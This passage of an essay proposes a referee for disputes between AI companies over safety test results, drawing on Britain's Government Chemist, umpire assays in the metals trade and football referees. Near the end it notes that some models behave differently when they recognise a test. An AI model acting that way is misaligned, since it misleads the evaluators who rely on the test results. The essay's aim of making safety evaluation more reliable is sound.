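The adjudicator would also need protection from lawsuits. Since 1995, football's laws have stated that referees aren't liable for losses their decisions cause a club. A ruling on a safety test could cost a company far more than a lost match costs a club, and an adjudicator who feared a lawsuit might favour the side with more lawyers. Arbitrators usually have legal immunity for their decisions, which is another reason to use formal arbitration.

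### When a final ruling is wrong

Making a ruling binding also makes its mistakes more harmful. While a dispute is open, customers at least know that somebody got a much worse result, but after a final ruling people might stop looking for the problem.

An appeal could correct some of these mistakes, but it could also introduce new ones. Suppose the adjudicator decides 10% of disputes wrongly and the loser always appeals. An appeal panel reverses 70% of her wrong rulings but also 5% of her correct ones. The share of disputes with a wrong final result is then

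0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

That is a modest improvement for the effort of a second hearing. If the panel reversed only 1% of the correct rulings, the share of wrong rulings would fall to 3.9%, but if it reversed 10% of them, the share would rise to 12% and the appeal would do more harm than good. The panel should therefore hesitate to replace the adjudicator's view of a borderline answer with its own. An appeal would be more useful for correcting clear errors, such as a ruling based on the wrong version of the model, and for considering evidence that emerged later.

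Companies in the United States would have to set up this panel themselves. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that a contract can't widen the grounds on which courts review an award under the Federal Arbitration Act. A contract can still send an appeal to a second group of arbitrators before the award becomes final.

The contract should also specify which figure stands during an appeal. If the adjudicator has ruled for the 18%, the developer could publish that figure at once with a note that it is appealing. If the ruling was wrong, the developer would lose some sales for a few weeks. Leaving the 2% in place until the appeal ended would give the developer a reason to prolong it, and if the adjudicator was right, people would be relying on the wrong figure during that time.

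If a ruling was too lenient but suited both companies, neither would appeal. The companies could also let an outsider appeal, perhaps a government institute with access to the confidential evidence. Companies that wanted a quick end to a private dispute would probably resist this.

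## Test disputes that third laboratories already settle

Under British food law and in the metals trade, two laboratories test the same material, and if their results differ, a third decides. These disputes resemble one over AI safety tests more closely than a football match does, because the two sides disagree about a measurement.

### The Government Chemist

Parliament passed Britain's first law against adulterated food in 1860, and in 1872 it added public analysts, the chemists who test food for local authorities. According to Braybrook's *The Government Chemist* (2025), a select committee proposed a central referee in 1874, and the Sale of Food and Drugs Act followed in 1875. Food therefore had a referee in law six years before football did. Braybrook now holds the referee's post, called the Government Chemist.

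Under *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013*, an officer who takes a sample for analysis normally divides it into three parts before any dispute arises. The officer gives one part to the food's owner, sends one to the public analyst and keeps the third. If dividing the sample would spoil the analysis, the officer sends all of it to the analyst, which leaves none for a referee to test.

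If a prosecution relies on the analyst's result, the officer may send the third part of the sample to the Government Chemist, and must do so if the prosecutor or a court requires it. The accused can also demand this, but may have to agree to pay a fee. Importers can use the same process when officials hold their goods at a port. Either side can therefore bring in the Government Chemist without the other's consent, which neither football club could do with a referee in 1881.

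According to its guidance, the Government Chemist usually charges £250 plus tax. This is typically 5% of the full cost, which implies that a case costs about £5,000. Public money covers most of the rest. The laboratory usually tests the sample three times on each of three days. Its chemists also add a known amount of the substance to clean material and check how much of it their method finds. Statisticians work out the uncertainty, and the Government Chemist reviews the result before both sides receive it. Afterwards the office asks both sides whether they found it independent.

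The check with a known amount can reveal that a test doesn't work. Hancock (2023), in *Review of Referee Cases*, describes a dispute over the fungicide captan in organic flaxseed, in which the owner's laboratory had used a common quick method. The referee's chemists tried that method on material to which they had added captan and recovered none of it, so a result of "not detected" could not show that the flaxseed was free of captan. They switched to another method and still found no captan in the flaxseed, and the officials let it into the country.

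A case about jasmine tea shows how the referee reaches a verdict. The official laboratory found 0.025 milligrams of the pesticide dinotefuran per kilogram, above the legal limit of 0.01. The owner's laboratory also detected the pesticide, but in an amount too small to measure reliably. The referee's result was 0.0115 ± 0.0046, so the true figure probably lay between 0.0069 and 0.0161. The tea passed even though the referee's best estimate was above the limit.

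C&I's *Beyond reasonable doubt* (2012) explains why. Food law is criminal law, so a sample fails only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above the limit. In 2024 some frozen okra did fail, with 0.021 ± 0.0079 milligrams of another pesticide against the same limit of 0.01.

The law also specifies how to combine results that differ. In 2023 the referee tested three samples from a consignment of dried figs for aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce. The limit was 6 micrograms per kilogram. One sample contained 8.3, one 0.2 and one less than 0.1. The average was below 3, but officials refused the figs entry because one sample over the limit is enough to reject a consignment. Without such a rule, two AI companies could argue for months about whether the average or the worst result counts.

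The referee sometimes overturns the official laboratory's findings. Hancock lists nine disputes over genetically modified rice products from China, and the referee overturned the official finding in four. In 2011 it overturned all four disputed findings on nitrofurans, a group of banned veterinary drugs. It then published advice on how to test for them, and by late 2012 it had received only one more dispute. Food Safety News' *GMOs and mycotoxins on Government Chemist’s radar* (2023) reports a case about a vitamin supplement in which the referee found that neither side had strong enough evidence to prove its claim.

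Some disputes end without the referee testing anything. The Government Chemist (2025) describes a dispute over a pesticide in passion fruit, in which the official laboratory found a mistake in its own calculation before the third part of the sample arrived, and it withdrew its finding. It may have checked its work more carefully because a referee was about to look at it.

There were only seven cases in 2020, 11 in 2021, ten in 2022 and one in 2023. In its strategy for 2023 to 2026, the office estimates that each case saves about £150,000 in court costs, and that an average of ten cases a year saves about £2.25 million. Ten cases at £150,000 each would save only £1.5 million, and some of those disputes would presumably never have reached court. But even a much smaller saving would justify spending £5,000 on a case. An AI adjudicator might also have few cases in some years, so she would need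 funding that didn't depend on the number of disputes.

### Umpire assays in the metals trade

When a mine sells gold-bearing material to a refiner, the price depends on how much gold it contains. Each side measures this with a test called an assay, and a small difference between the results can be worth a lot of money. 911Metallurgist's *Gold Refining Contract* describes the usual solution, in which the contract sets a tolerance called the "splitting limit". If the two results differ by less than that, the parties use the average. If they differ by more, a sample goes to an outside laboratory that the parties chose beforehand. This laboratory is called the umpire, but it has the same role as football's 1881 referee.

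Metals refiner Umicore's *Guideline for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) bases the final payment on the middle of three assays, one from each party and one from the umpire. The party whose result is farther from the umpire's pays for the umpire, and the two share the cost if they are equally far away.

In an invented example, the seller reports 52 grams of gold per tonne, the buyer reports 50, and the contract allows a difference of 1 gram. The result then depends on the umpire's assay:

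| Umpire's assay | Final figure | Who pays the umpire |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 50 | Seller |
| 51 | 51 | Both equally |
| 51.5 | 51.5 | Buyer |
| 53 | 52 | Buyer |

If the umpire's result is outside the range of the two parties' results, the final figure is whichever party's result is closer to the umpire's. Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts* reproduces a Gold Resource contract with the same rule. The rule protects both parties from a badly mistaken umpire, because the final figure always stays within the range of their own results.

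The rule also makes large exaggerations pointless. Suppose the material contains 50 grams per tonne, and the buyer and the umpire both measure it correctly. A seller who reports 54 gets a final figure of 50 and pays the umpire. But a seller who reports 50.9 stays within the tolerance, so the two parties' results are averaged to 50.45. On a shipment of 100 tonnes, that is an extra 45 grams of gold, worth almost $6,000 at an assumed price of $130 per gram. The buyer can cheat in the same way by reporting a figure that is slightly too low.

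A tolerance should therefore be no wider than the laboratories' honest measurement error requires. Dave Murray of Asahi Refining observes that parties most often negotiate the tolerance instead, with very little thought for how precisely anyone can measure.

### How the two systems meet the five premises

The first premise holds because most of these disputes are about facts, and the law or the contract already determines what follows from the measurement. *Government Chemist Programme Referee Cases Update* (Walker, 2016) describes one exception, involving jelly sweets that officials suspected of being a choking hazard. The ban covered jelly "of a firm consistence" that people were meant to swallow in one bite, and it wasn't clear that these sweets qualified. The referee passed the case back to the food regulator for another analyst to examine a new sample.

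Both systems also handle neutrality reasonably well. A government department funds the Government Chemist's work, and neither the local authority nor the trader chooses him. A private company, LGC, runs his laboratory, and the group that oversees the programme includes people from industry as well as regulators and academics. In the metals trade, one contract that Law Insider reproduces has the parties agree on several umpire laboratories and use them in turn, so a laboratory that displeases one side still gets its next case, at least until the contract ends.

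The law sets the common rules in one system, and the contract sets them in the other. Under a Thompson Creek contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Method for Determining Final Analysis Clause in Contracts*, both parties must measure gold and silver by fire assay, a method that separates the metal by melting. The contract also specifies how to correct for metal lost in the process, and the umpire must follow the same instructions.

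For the fourth premise, the third sample lets the referee examine the material itself. Metals traders sometimes keep a third sample too. A contract in the English court case *Westbrook Resources Ltd v Globe Metallurgical Inc* called for three sets of sealed samples: one for the buyer, one for the seller and one in reserve.

The three samples still have to be alike. FoodNavigator-USA's *‘Hot spots’ of veterinary residues found in corned beef case* (2017) describes a dispute over 54,000 cans of corned beef from Brazil. The limit for residues of a veterinary drug was 100 micrograms per kilogram. The official laboratory found 245 ± 65, and the importer's laboratory found 77. The referee upheld the official finding but also found that the drug was concentrated in some parts of the consignment, so both laboratories may have measured their own samples correctly.

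The rulings are binding in practice because somebody already controls the goods or the money. Suffolk Coastal Port Health Authority's *Retesting Failed Laboratory Samples* (2013) tells importers that all parties must obey the referee's decision, and port officials can hold the food until they comply. In the metals trade, the final assay determines payment, and a buyer who pays less breaks the contract.

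Both systems meet all five premises fairly well. They also use the 1881 arrangement, which football gave up after ten years but food law has used for 151 years. They are therefore better evidence than football that AI developers could keep testing their own models and still accept a referee.

### Applying the same methods to AI tests

These systems work mainly because both sides share a single sample, specify the test method, agree on a tolerance in advance and face a penalty if they are wrong.

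Two AI companies could share a sample by writing 3,000 requests together, shuffling them and dividing them into three lots of 1,000. The developer and the rival would each test the same frozen version of the model with one lot. The adjudicator would keep the third lot secret, so the developer couldn't train the model on it. Shuffling matters for the same reason as in the corned beef case, because one company might otherwise get most of the requests that work. The model's saved answers are easier to share than food, since all three parties can read the same ones.

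The companies could name the method in articles of agreement like the invented ones above. Without a named method, the metals rule gives silly results. Suppose the adjudicator made five attempts per request, while the developer made one and the rival made ten. Her result of 9.6% would fall between the developer's 2% and the rival's 18.3%. The rival would have to pay her because its figure is slightly farther from hers than the developer's is, although all three had measured correctly.

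A tolerance is easy to calculate for AI tests. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 2% and two honest testers each send it 1,000 requests. If chance is the only difference between them, their results will be within

1.96 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0123, or about 1.2 percentage points,

of each other 95% of the time. The 2 under the square root is there because both results vary by chance. If the companies report 1.6% and 2.5%, they don't need an adjudicator. The gap between 2% and 18% is about 13 times the tolerance.

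The contract should set the tolerance as a formula, because it changes with the failure rate and the number of requests. The tolerance would be about 3.4 points at a true failure rate of 18%, but only 0.4 points at 2% with 10,000 requests each. One in twenty pairs of honest results will still exceed it, so companies that compare 20 different tests should expect about one false alarm.

The tolerance also allows only for chance, so it can hide a biased grader. The two imaginary graders from earlier, which wrongly flagged 3% and 1% of harmless answers, would on average report 4.8% and 2.9% for a model with a true rate of 2%. The tolerance at those rates is about 1.7 points, so two tests of 1,000 requests would reveal the bias only about 60% of the time. The bias would be easier to see if both graders marked the same answers, as in the invented agreement.

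Averaging two results that differ by less than the tolerance works well for metals, because slightly more gold means a slightly higher price. It works less well when a decision depends on a threshold. If a safety framework requires extra precautions above 2.5%, results of 2% and 3% are close but lead to different decisions. The companies should then run a larger test instead of averaging the results.

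They would also have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. A result of 2% from 1,000 requests has a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3%. The rule that let the jasmine tea through would exempt the model from the extra precautions because its true rate might be below 2.5%, while a more cautious rule would require them because the rate might be above 2.5%. The food rule makes sense in court because it protects people from criminal punishment on doubtful evidence, but that is a poor reason to release a model that might help someone make a nerve agent.

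Under the metals rule, the company whose figure was farther from the adjudicator's would pay for the adjudication, an expense a large developer would hardly notice. The middle-figure rule would probably do more to discourage exaggeration, since a company would gain nothing by reporting an extreme number.

### Where the comparison with food and metals fails

Testing tea doesn't change how much pesticide it contains, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The adjudicator's set of requests could therefore give a different result even with a perfect method.

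Rare failures are another difficulty, and food testing has a similar one. The Suffolk port authority warns that it may not provide a referee sample for microbes, partly because they spread unevenly through food. If one sample contains salmonella and the next doesn't, the food may still be dangerous. Likewise, a model that gives a working recipe for a nerve agent once in 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of giving none in the adjudicator's 1,000. So if the rival has saved a genuine example, it should still count even if the adjudicator's rerun produces none.

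The largest difference is that "harmful" has no reference standard. A laboratory that measures copper can check its accuracy on material whose copper content is already known, but nobody can supply an AI answer whose exact degree of harmfulness is already known.

Food referees also struggle when they lack a good standard. Walker describes a case in which a shop sold squid as arrow squid from the South West Pacific. The public analyst identified an Argentine species from its DNA, while the company's laboratory found arrow squid. The referee found that the DNA matched both kinds of squid about equally well in the reference databases, which contained too few specimens to tell them apart. He concluded that both laboratories had been justified.

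In another of Walker's cases, three commercial kits tested one sample of ground cumin for almond protein and gave readings of 11.1, 1.4 and 3.3 milligrams per kilogram. Further tests found DNA from mahaleb, a spice made from cherry kernels, and nothing unique to almonds. The kits had reacted to a related plant, much as an AI grader might flag a harmless answer because it contains alarming words. Walker lists the lack of reference materials and methods as a general problem with allergen tests.

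Walker also quotes the American judge Robert Jackson, who said of the Supreme Court, "we are infallible only because we are final". He uses the remark to ask whether a referee has the last word because he is right, or is right only because he has the last word. A referee with a good method and a uniform sample can have the last word because he is right. An adjudicator deciding whether a history of segregation was harmful would be much closer to being right only because he has the last word.

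The marked examples in the invented agreement would show the adjudicator only what the companies had agreed to call harmful. She could check some kinds of harm in a better way. If a model writes code to break into a computer, she can run it against a test machine and see whether it gets in. For a nerve agent recipe, she would have to rely on the opinion of chemists, because nobody should make the poison to test the recipe.
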